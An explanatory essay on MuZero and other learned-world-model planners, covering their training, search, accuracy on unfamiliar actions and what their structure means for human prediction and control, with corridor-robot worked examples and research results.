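# Whether AI systems that learn their own world model and plan with it are harder to predict and control

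## Written rules, learned rules and what "harder to predict and control" means

Some AI systems choose what to do by predicting the result of each available action and taking the one with the best predicted result. The part of the system that makes these predictions is called its world model. People wrote the world models of classic chess programs by hand, but many newer systems learn theirs from data. The question is whether a system that plans with a learned world model is harder for people to predict and control than one that plans with a handwritten model.

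A conventional chess program contains the rules of chess as code. When the program tries out a bishop move, the code computes the exact position that results, then does the same for each possible reply, so every position in the search could arise on a real board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program built at the company DeepMind that has no such code. It learned chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games by playing them. The games ran under their ordinary rules, but MuZero had to learn the consequences of moves from experience, using a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical settings that training adjusts. When MuZero tries out a bishop move, the network produces a list of numbers, called a latent state, that represents the resulting situation.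 Training does not require these numbers "to match the unknown, true state of the environment", only to be useful for predicting who will win and what to play.

### A robot in a corridor

The vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting and receiving a numerical score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains it in full, but a toy example is enough here.

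A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Square 1 is the top of a staircase, square 5 holds a charging dock, and the robot stands on square 3. The robot's *state* is the number of its square. It has two *actions*, left and right. A *transition* is the change in state that an action causes, such as from 3 to 4 when the robot moves right. Each move also brings a *reward*: −1 for an ordinary move (because it drains the battery), +10 for the move onto the dock and −10 for the move onto the staircase. The run ends when the robot reaches the dock or the staircase. The designers express what they want from the robot through the reward function, which assigns these numbers.

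A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. "Always go right" is a policy. The *value* of a state is the total future reward to expect from it under a given policy. If the robot always goes right, square 4 has a value of 10, square 3 has −1 + 10 = 9, and square 2 has 8. This way of computing each value from the value of the next state is the Bellman equation, and it handles chance as well. Suppose the floor at square 4 is wet, and one attempt in five to roll right leaves the robot where it was, at the usual cost of 1. Then

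V(4) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1 + V(4)),

which gives V(4) = 9.75, and the value of square 3 falls to 8.75. (Plaat's general version also multiplies future rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards can count for less. The factor here is 1.)

*Planning* means trying out sequences of actions on a world model before moving, which a robot that always goes right does not do. If the robot starts on square 3 with a dry floor and looks two moves ahead, it has four sequences to try. Left-left scores −11, left-right and right-left score −2 each, and right-right scores 9, so the robot goes right. The number of sequences doubles with each extra move, so there are more than a million of them at twenty moves. It grows even faster in chess, where a position usually offers dozens of moves instead of the corridor's two. Practical planners therefore try only some of the sequences, stop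 well short of the end, and estimate how good the situation they have reached is, an estimate called the *evaluation*.

A world model can come from the rules of the problem or from learning, as Plaat notes. A programmer can write "right adds one to the number of the square", or the robot can drive up and down, log what happens and fit a function to the log. Both models can be wrong about the wet floor, since the programmer may not have known about it and the robot may have done all its driving on dry days. The programmer's mistake is easier to find, because anyone who reads the rule can see that it leaves no room for slipping. The fitted function is a mass of numbers, and no single number shows that the puddle was left out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, similarly notes that a simulator built from physics can come with explicit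 statements of where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises beyond them. Board games are a favourable case for written rules because the rules describe the game exactly, whereas hand-written physics can be wrong about a corridor.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, and researchers apply the name to anything from video generators to robot controllers. In the narrower sense that matters for planning, a world model takes a situation and an action and returns what comes next, whereas a policy takes a situation and returns an action. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. They count MuZero as having a world model, even though it never generates a picture of the board, because its search repeatedly uses the learned transitions to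 compare actions.

### Three things called "rules"

People often describe MuZero as playing "without rules", and whether that is right depends on which rules they mean.

The rules of the environment describe what happens, such as how a bishop moves or what "right" does in the corridor, but not what anyone ought to do. A planner has written rules if its designers wrote these rules in code or mathematics and built them in.

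A rule of behaviour specifies what to do, such as "If the battery is below a fifth, go right." Production systems, an older style of AI program, consist largely of such if-then rules, plus an interpreter that finds a rule whose condition fits the current state and carries out its action. Strictly, a rule-based system is one whose behaviour follows from conditions and actions that people wrote. A chess program that chooses moves by searching is mostly not rule-based in this sense, even though its code contains the rules of chess, because nobody wrote down which move to play in each position.

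Prohibitions rule out certain outcomes, such as entering the staircase. MuZero has no written account of its environment's dynamics and no written instructions for how to play, but designers can add a prohibition to it, as they can to any other planner, in two main ways. One is to put a penalty in the reward function, like the −10 in the corridor. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that with penalties, optimisation may trade a violation against gains elsewhere. If the robot is offered 30 for delivering a parcel to the floor below, the route down the stairs scores −1 − 10 + 30 = 19, compared with 9 for going to the dock. The planner therefore takes the stairs, which is the correct choice under this reward function.

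The other way is a filter, also called a shield, which sits between the planner and the motors and removes forbidden actions. On square 2 it removes "left", so the robot cannot take that action however high the reward. But the same paper warns that such checks protect only locally. A filter that looks one move ahead cannot help a robot that is already rolling too fast to brake. The filter also needs the information that "left" from square 2 leads to the stairs. That is a transition, so somebody has to write it down or the system has to learn it. If the system learns it, the question about learned world models applies to the filter too.

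### Five designs

Five designs, arranged so that neighbours differ as little as possible, make it easier to see what learned rules change.

| Design | Rules of the environment | Evaluation | How it picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | Not represented separately | None | Written if-then rules |
| Deep Blue | Written | Handwritten | Search |
| AlphaZero | Written | Learned | Search |
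| MuZero | Learned | Learned | Search |
| Network with no separate model | Not represented separately | Learned, if it has one | Directly from the network's output |

People wrote the controller's behaviour directly, but for Deep Blue they wrote a description of the environment instead. Deep Blue was the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the machine's success partly to a purpose-built chess chip, massive parallelism and a complex evaluation function. Programs of this family score a position on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a weight that people have tuned. People can inspect every component, but the search that produces the move is far too large for anyone to follow by hand.

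AlphaZero replaces the handwritten evaluation with a learned one. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of each game. It began with random moves and played against itself, which trained its neural network to estimate the outcome from any position and to propose promising moves (the policy prior). AlphaZero also searches differently. Deep Blue and similar programs use alpha-beta search, which discards a line of play once it can prove that another line makes it irrelevant, along with many handcrafted shortcuts. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that look best so far and explores the rest very little. In chess it examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta program of the time. If AlphaZero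 turns out to be harder to anticipate than Deep Blue, the learned evaluation, the new search or both could be the cause.

The change from AlphaZero to MuZero is much cleaner. AlphaZero's search uses the written rules to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise when the game is over. In MuZero, a learned network does all three, except that MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the real position. Deeper in the search there is no such list, and the network has learned not to propose moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game, such as after checkmate, where the network is supposed to keep predicting the same result.

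The two programs are otherwise similar, sharing the general form of the search and, in board games, running 800 simulations per move. The remaining differences look minor. MuZero's network had 16 blocks of layers for each evaluation where AlphaZero's had 20, and in chess MuZero's input covered the last 100 board states instead of the last 8, so that it could predict draws correctly. MuZero also matched AlphaZero's playing strength, which helps the comparison because a much stronger player might be harder to anticipate just by being stronger. Of the four steps, only this one comes close to isolating the effect of learned rules.

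The last step removes both the world model and the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried something like it on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, training a version of MuZero's network to estimate the value of each action directly from experience and running it without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. But the training objective had also changed, so the result doesn't show how much the model alone contributed. The distinction between systems that plan and systems that don't is also less sharp than the table suggests. MuZero itself played Atari games well when it took its moves straight from the policy prior, presumably because training had already given the network much of the benefit of search. And a network with no separate model may still behave as if it plans, which would make it an *implicit planner* rather than an *explicit planner* like MuZero.

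Whether MuZero is "harder" to predict and control depends on what it is compared with. It lacks a part of AlphaZero that people could read, but unlike a network with no separate model, it has a part that people can at least query, by feeding in an action and looking at what the model predicts. The Shanghai team notes that an explicit representation of the environment's dynamics offers a more structured path to transparency than a black-box policy does, but that the representation is itself a neural network and therefore hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues add that unsafe behaviour can start in the reading of the situation, the predicted dynamics, the stated objective, the planning or the execution, so treating the whole system as a single policy makes it harder to see where to intervene. MuZero could well be harder to control than AlphaZero but easier to control than a network with no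 model at all.

### Four questions

"Predict and control" also bundles together several abilities that people may or may not have.

How well people can foresee a system's next actions depends on who is forecasting and what resources they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measures unpredictability as the smallest error that any forecaster from a given class can achieve with given resources at a given distance into the future. With unlimited resources, a forecaster can predict any deterministic program perfectly by running a copy. When outcomes are random, even the best possible forecast has some error. For a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, its average squared error is 0.21. The interesting cases are between these extremes, such as predicting what a planner will do without repeating its whole computation.

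Foreseeing a system's failures is a different problem from predicting exactly what it will do, because the forecast is only about whether things will go well. The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5 per cent. For one of them, performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a formula with a single variable can forecast it and the owner can keep the car off winding roads. For two others, no simple pattern in the road or the fog helps forecast performance. A system can also be perfectly predictable and still be bad, as with a car that fails on every trip.

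People may specify a goal that differs from what they want. The corridor robot is rewarded for reaching its dock, where its run ends, even if the building manager wanted a clean floor. In MuZero, the search adds up rewards and values that the network predicts, so prediction errors can distort the goal the planner pursues even when people specified it correctly.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. Rejecting a decision in advance requires examining the plan behind it. A person can replay AlphaZero's planned moves on a board and see every position the program used in that line. MuZero's planned moves can be replayed too, but the board doesn't show the latent states its network computed from them. People can stop a system without understanding its plan, provided they have a working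 switch and someone notices the problem in time.

Someone may be able to predict a system's actions but not their outcome, or the reverse, even when the system is very simple. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its next move but can safely bet that it will win. Anyone can predict each action of the robot that always goes right, but someone who doesn't know about the puddle will still be wrong about when the robot arrives.

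## How MuZero learns a model and plans with it

MuZero's world model is a chain of three neural networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call the representation function *h*, the dynamics function *g* and the prediction function *f*.

The representation function converts recent observations into a first latent state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In an Atari game, they are the last 32 screen images plus the last 32 actions, since an action in a video game may have no visible effect. The resulting latent state is a stack of 256 grids of numbers. Each grid is 19 by 19 in Go and 6 by 6 in Atari, so MuZero represents an Atari situation with 9,216 numbers.

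The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and returns a reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

Feeding the result back into *g* with another action gives a state two steps ahead, and the search can repeat this to look further ahead. The same inputs always give the same output, so this version of MuZero can't represent two different outcomes of one action.

The prediction function takes a latent state and returns the policy prior and the value:

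pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Suppose the corridor robot had these networks and stood on square 3 with a dry floor. *h* would turn its camera images into s⁰. Given s⁰ and "right", *g* should return a reward of −1 and a new latent state s¹. Given s¹, *f* should return a value close to 10 and a high probability for "right", but none of the three networks would output the robot's new position, "square 4".

### What training asks of the networks

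MuZero generates its own training data. It plays games using its current networks, searches before every move, and stores the games along with how often each search tried each action.

Training then picks a moment from a stored game. It computes s⁰ from what MuZero had observed by that moment and applies *g* five times, using the five actions that MuZero really took next. This gives six latent states, counting s⁰, and training compares the predictions from each of them with what happened in the game. The total error, or loss, is

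loss = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps k = 0 to 5. The first term compares the predicted reward r with the reward u that the game gave. The second compares the predicted value v with the return z. The third compares the policy prior p with π, the share of visits that each action received in the stored search. θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the three networks, and the last term discourages large ones.

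In board games, z is the final result (−1, 0 or +1), and the reward term drops out because there are no rewards before the end. Atari games can last half an hour, so MuZero trains partly on its own estimates. For these games, z is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of all later rewards.

No term in the loss compares s³ with the board three moves later, or even with the latent state that *h* would compute from that board, so the numbers in a latent state have meaning only in combination with the networks that use them. If the 256 grids were shuffled into a different order and *g* and *f* were changed to match, every prediction would stay the same, and so would the loss. The latent state may still contain a recognisable picture of the board.

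The search and the networks improve each other. A search usually finds a better policy than the prior it started from. Training then moves the prior towards the search's result, so the next search starts from a better prior. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a paper on planning under time pressure, identifies this loop as expert iteration. The loop takes a lot of computing. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 specialised chips to play games and 16 to train the networks on them.

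### How the search chooses

The search grows a tree from s⁰, one simulation at a time. Each simulation takes the highest-scoring action at each node until it reaches an action that the search has not tried there. It then calls *g* once to get the new latent state and *f* once to get that state's prior and value. It adds the predicted rewards to the value and uses the total to update the averages along the path.

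The score that decides each fork is

score = Q + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through this action, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Total visits" counts the visits to all the actions at the fork. The second term is a bonus for actions to which *f* gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The factor c is 1.25 plus a small logarithmic correction, which is less than 0.001 at ten total visits and 0.04 at 800.

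Suppose action A has a Q of 0.50, a prior of 0.8 and 8 visits, while action B has a Q of 0.55, a prior of 0.2 and 2 visits. The scores are

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √10 / 9 = 0.85

B: 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √10 / 3 = 0.81

The search goes down A again because the prior favours A so strongly, although B has the better results so far. If two more visits leave A's average at 0.50, A's score falls to 0.81 while B's rises to 0.84, and the search switches to B. A poor result would make it switch sooner. If the next simulation through A returns 0.32, A's average drops to 0.48 and B's score is already higher.

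A very low prior is harder to overcome. An untried action starts with a Q of 0, so its score is just the bonus. With a prior of 0.01, that bonus reaches only about 0.36 after 800 visits to other actions. If one of those actions keeps an average value of 0.50, the search won't try the low-prior action during those visits. The prior is therefore a good guide to which moves a given search will consider, although during self-play in board games MuZero adds random noise to it so that low-prior moves are sometimes tried.

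AlphaZero's search has the same feature, so learned rules don't cause it, but they do affect Q. AlphaZero's Q averages the network's evaluations of positions that could really arise, whereas MuZero's averages evaluations of latent states computed by *g*. An error in *g* can change these averages and therefore the choice of move.

When the search ends, MuZero chooses an action by its visit count rather than its Q. *Finding the Time to Think* explains that a program of this kind normally plays the most-visited action when it is playing to win, which here is A. During training, MuZero picks at random, with odds that depend on the visits. In Atari, a "temperature" setting initially sets the odds of A to B at 80 to 20, in line with their 8 and 2 visits, and late in training shifts them to more than 99 to 1. Some of MuZero's unpredictability during training is therefore deliberate, and its designers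 can turn it off.

### What replaces the written rules

Because MuZero's networks take over from the written rules inside the search, a person can conclude less from its search tree than from AlphaZero's.

MuZero's chess network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of moves, many of which are illegal in any given position. The search rules out illegal moves only in the actual current position. At later moves in the search, only the network's training steers it away from them, so it can still include a move by a knight that the opponent has already captured.

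Once AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, the program has the result for certain. In MuZero the result of checkmate is another learned estimate.

Someone who replays a line from MuZero's search tree could find an illegal move, or moves after checkmate, which can't happen with AlphaZero. The move MuZero actually plays is always legal, because it must come from a written list of legal moves. This is a small example of a written rule controlling a learned planner, though the rule covers only the next move.

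### The results of 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether the learned model would still work well in longer searches than those used in training. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds a move, a hundred times the thinking time in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model.

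MuZero still set a record on the 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, its median score was 2,041. The previous record-holder, R2D2, which has no world model, had a median of 1,921, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, which searches old games again with newer networks, reached a median of 731 with a hundredth of the experience.

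MuZero failed completely in some games, and the median score doesn't show which ones. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0.4 in Venture, where the human scored 1,188. In Skiing it did worse than random play. R2D2 did just as badly in Skiing but scored about 2,000 in each of the other two games, so neither planning nor the lack of it explains all three failures.

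The results don't show how much the search contributes after training. To find out, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested reduced versions of MuZero on eight tasks in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They scored each version on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 47. Adding deep search only to produce training targets raised this to 69, and adding it only to choose actions during training raised it to 67. They concluded that planning helps mostly while the system is learning. Much of a trained MuZero's behaviour may therefore come from searches run during training, which can't be inspected by looking at its current search tree.

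### Value equivalence

A model that doesn't depict its environment can still be good enough for planning, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the conditions. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator turns v into a new set of numbers:

(T v)(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

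Here r is the reward for the action that π takes in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if this calculation gives the same result on both models for every policy and function in those sets.

An equivalent model can predict rewards and states that never occur, as the wet corridor shows. On square 4, moving right brings +10 four times in five and −1 otherwise, which averages 7.8. Afterwards, either the run is over, which is worth 0, or the robot is still on square 4, which is worth 9.75. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1.95, and 7.8 + 1.95 = 9.75, the correct value of square 4. Suppose a model predicts that moving right always brings a reward of 7.8 and leads to a state worth 1.95. The robot never receives a reward of 7.8, and no square is worth 1.95, but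 the model is still equivalent to the real corridor for the policy "always go right" and its value function. MuZero's *g* gives only one outcome per action, so a blend like this is roughly the best it could learn at the puddle. A person who queried the model would get the right expected score but couldn't tell from it that the robot sometimes slips.

Requiring more of the model rules out such answers. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models can only shrink as policies and functions are added, and that only a perfect model is left once every policy and function is included. They also gave a bound on how quickly the set shrinks. With five squares and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 40 free numbers. If the model must be right for "always left" and "always right" with three independent functions, at most 20 are left. With five functions, none are left,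 so the model must match the true probabilities.

MuZero's training covers many action sequences, and at each step it checks the value and the probability of every action. Grimm and colleagues suggested that this may come close to capturing everything planning needs, and that it might explain MuZero's strong results, but they offered this as a conjecture that leaves out many details. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) attributes the lack of formal analysis of MuZero to its complexity, and studies the same style of learning in much simpler linear systems. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely MuZero's model resembles its environment.

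Designers accept this vagueness because a model of limited size can't capture everything. On small tasks such as finding a way through four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to match the transitions, especially when the models were very small. But a model trained for value equivalence can leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward. If there is a vase in the corridor and breaking it doesn't change the reward, MuZero's training doesn't push its model to keep track of the vase. Wang and colleagues list this as the characteristic safety problem of such models, since a model that is sufficient for the task may omit facts that matter for safety. These omissions are also a problem for anyone who wants to change the goal later.

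### Models that predict what the system will observe

Most other learned world models train on observations as well as rewards. The best-known are the Dreamer series. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) described the third version, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4.

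Dreamer 4 has one network that compresses video frames into lists of numbers, and another that predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the actions. Both learn first from recorded video. The system then adds a policy and a reward model, and improves the policy by training it inside the world model's predictions. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first system to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded play, without practising in the game.

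Unlike MuZero, Dreamer lets people turn its predictions back into pictures, because its compression network learns by filling in hidden parts of frames. But Dreamer uses its model mainly to train a policy, which then acts without a tree search like MuZero's. People can watch the imagined experience that shaped the policy, but they have no search tree to examine for a particular action.

A second group of models, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, predicts an encoding of the next image rather than the image itself. Both start with an encoder already trained to summarise images or video, and learn to predict how an action will change the summary. A planner can then look for actions whose predicted summary is close to that of a goal image. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued for this approach, saying that predicting every pixel wastes capacity on details of light and texture. *A Definition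 and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the aim, but argues that reconstructing the image is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost.

The two approaches are also converging. Zenke Lab's *New paper* announces Dreamer-CDP, a 2026 variant of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, because reconstruction can bias the model towards visually rich details that are irrelevant to the task. This may improve the model, but it leaves no reconstructed images for people to inspect.

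| World model | What it predicts | What a person can look at | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written game rules | The exact next position | Every imagined position | Nothing about the position |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Those numbers at each imagined step | Anything that doesn't affect them |
| Dreamer 4 | Encoded video frames | Imagined video | Wrong physics that looks right |
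| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 | Encodings of images or video | Distance to the goal's encoding, or pictures if someone trains a decoder | Details the encoder dropped |
| Spatial models | Objects, or which parts of space will be full | A predicted map | Rare or concealed objects |

Wang and colleagues warn that even a convincing video can conceal errors about causes and physics, so imagined video does not prove that the model is sound. Training a model to predict images also may not change what the planner does. When Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero to predict observations too, the model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero's behaviour hardly changed. Designers might therefore be able to add pictures for human observers with little loss of performance. The pictures would give people more to check, but the planner would be about as safe or unsafe as before.

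### MuZero at work

MuZero's main practical use has been compressing video for YouTube. A video encoder sets how strongly to compress each frame, and each setting affects the quality of later frames and the number of bits left for them. The encoder's code is known, but no simple equation describes these effects, so a learned model is attractive.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) had MuZero choose the compression setting for each video frame. It received a reward of +1 for beating its own past average on the same video and −1 for falling short, with the size limit taking priority over quality. On 3,062 test clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28 per cent fewer bits than the encoder's standard method for the same quality. It exceeded the target size in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for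 the standard method.

MuZero's usual training targets weren't enough for this job. Mandhane and colleagues also trained the networks to predict measurements of the encoding, and found these extra predictions "crucial" for learning a model that the search could use. MuZero's first big application therefore partly returned to a model that describes its environment.

The tested video-compression system used tree search only during training. Encoding has to be quick, so after training the system took the setting that its policy network rated most probable. Although the policy was trained with a planner, at run time it belongs with the networks that have no separate model. If YouTube's version works the same way, its years of successful operation are little evidence of how a learned-model planner behaves when it is planning live.

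DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4 per cent on part of YouTube's live traffic. *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) described two ways the system surprised its engineers. MuZero often ignored a rule of thumb about which frames should get the most bits, but did well anyway. In slideshows, however, it tended to give bits to the transitions, which contain movement, and too few to the slides, which are what people look at. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, explained that the system doesn't understand how people experience video. This suggests that the fault lay more in the measure of quality MuZero was maximising than in its predictions. A planner with a perfect model of the encoder could have made the same mistake. Engineers had to notice the problem before they could fix it,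 but they didn't need to understand the latent states, because they could add hard-coded rules for videos of that type.

By 2023, MuZero was also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). In December 2020, the US Air Force tested a modified version of MuZero that operated the radar of a U-2 spy plane in flight, according to The Washington Times (2020). Kahn adds that the exercise simulated a strike on an enemy airbase, and that DeepMind, which has said it will not do military work, took no part.

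### Descendants

Later researchers have removed several of the original limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces MuZero's influence on methods that learn from less data, learn from recordings, choose among large sets of possible actions, and handle environments that involve chance. In the puddle example, a model that handles chance can treat "moved" and "slipped" as separate outcomes.

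Researchers also added a consistency loss in 2021, according to *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025). This term pushes the latent state that *g* predicts towards the one that *h* computes from the real next observation. The numbers in the latent state still have no fixed meaning, but MuZero descendants trained with this term are no longer purely value-equivalent, so findings about the 2019 program may not carry over to them.

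*OptionZero* (2025) adds "options", sequences of several actions that the search can treat as a single move. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, which trains one large model to plan in many different tasks, whereas the original MuZero needed a separate training run for each game.

*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* applies MuZero's approach to a method for solving optimisation problems exactly. The method splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that provably can't contain the best answer. The learned planner only chooses how to split. A bad choice makes the solver slower but can't make its answer wrong, because the hand-written procedure around the planner stays correct whatever the planner chooses. Few uses of a learned model are protected this completely.

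Written rules also remain useful in new research. In *Finding the Time to Think*, the clock keeps running while the program plans, so the program has to predict what situation it will be in after the actions it has already committed to. It uses a perfect simulator for this, because its plan has to start from the exact situation in which the next action will take effect.

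## What MuZero's learned model gets right and wrong

MuZero's model doesn't have to depict the environment, but the search depends on its predictions of reward and value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) measures how good these predictions are and finds that the model is accurate for the way MuZero already plays, but gets worse as the play becomes less familiar.

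### Accuracy on usual and unusual play

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks). None of the tasks involved chance or hidden information. The researchers saved each agent's networks at several points in training to see how accuracy changed.

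They measured the error by comparing the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions, starting from a real situation, with the total the environment gave. In the dry corridor, moving right twice from square 3 brings −1 + 10 = 9. If a model predicted −1 and then 8, its total would be 7 and its error 2. For a whole policy, they averaged the differences over the sequences the policy would produce, so overestimates could cancel underestimates.

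The easiest test used the agent's own behaviour, which had produced the training data. Predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily with each further step. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the furthest ahead that the models were trained to predict. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data, at horizons covered in training.

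He and colleagues then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become more pronounced with training, possibly because a well-trained agent varies its actions less and so sees fewer alternatives.

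Many of those unlikely sequences were ones no sensible player would choose, so the researchers also tested the model on policies the agent had actually learned. They used the model from one point in training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the better policies that the agent learned later, so a deeper search with an early model would have been unlikely to find them. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

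Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a model with one outcome per action, like the original MuZero's, can still give correct values one step ahead in a random environment. But if a descendant of MuZero has a model that draws random outcomes, MuZero's loss pushes it towards outcomes that vary too little. On the wet square 4, moving right leads to a situation worth 0 four times in five and 9.75 otherwise. A model that draws these outcomes with the correct probabilities will often draw a different one from what really happened. This adds an average of 0.8 × 0.2 × 9.75² ≈ 15.2 to its squared error, compared with a model that always predicts the average of 1.95. More data doesn't remove this bias. Voelcker and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the extra term when training the model, and using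 a different loss for the value function.

### The policy prior as a restraint

If the model is unreliable for unusual actions, a search that considers many of them should do badly. He et al. tested this by replacing the policy prior with one that gave every action the same probability. To make the results depend on the model itself, they also removed the value network from the search and scored each situation by continuing with random actions inside the model.

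Without the prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, search with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was small compared with the improvement from searching with the true rules. It never did better than the prior alone in Breakout.

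They concluded that the prior does more in MuZero than in AlphaZero, where it saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero it also keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well, because the prior learns to imitate the agent's usual behaviour and the model is most accurate on that behaviour. A direct check in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps supported this. The action sequences that the search tried had smaller value errors with the prior than without it. The check covers only one simple task early in training, but it fits the pattern for rare action sequences in all three tasks.

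Hamrick and colleagues had found a related weakness in the value network. They replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned model with the real simulator. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which has five actions, a five-step breadth-first search tries each action once and takes the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the prior without search, probably because the value network makes its largest errors after actions the agent seldom takes.

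Both MuZero's learned model and its learned evaluation cause failures. He et al. still saw failures after removing the value network, so the model was responsible. Hamrick et al. found that supplying the true rules didn't eliminate failures either, which they could then attribute to the evaluation. AlphaZero, which is given the rules, also has a learned evaluation, so written rules would remove only part of MuZero's trouble with unfamiliar moves.

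The prior also restrains a long search less than a short one, because the bonus for neglected actions grows until the search tries them.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

Value errors measure how wrong a model is, but they don't identify its specific mistakes. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues examined the model with a decoder, an extra network that converts a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained one MuZero agent with a decoder for each of five games: Go on a small 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

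The decoder changed what the agents learned, though it didn't greatly change how well they played. The researchers trained it together with MuZero's networks, which pushed the latent states to contain a picture, something the original MuZero's training does not do. For the Atari games, the researchers also added the consistency loss that many descendants of MuZero use. The decoded pictures may therefore make the original MuZero's model look better than it is.

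In positions from recent games, the stones decoded from MuZero's latent state in Go and Gomoku were accurate. The decoded Atari pictures were roughly right, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred and the ball in Breakout was missing. The agent still averaged about 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The latent state probably contained the ball and the decoder failed to draw it, so an object's absence from the picture doesn't prove that the planner lacks information about it.

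Results were worse for positions from the start of training, when the agents played badly. Stones appeared where there were none, and bricks and ghosts vanished. The networks had trained on games like these early on, but training at any point used only recent games (40,000 for the board games), so the model had probably lost some of what it had learned about weak play.

Guei and colleagues also decoded latent states after several imagined moves. The decoded board positions were accurate for a few moves and blurred after 20, but they still mostly followed the real game. The Atari images got much worse beyond five steps, the number covered in training. Guei and colleagues suggest board games are easier to learn because they look simpler. These results are somewhat reassuring for Go, but a robot's camera images are much more like Atari screens, or even harder to learn.

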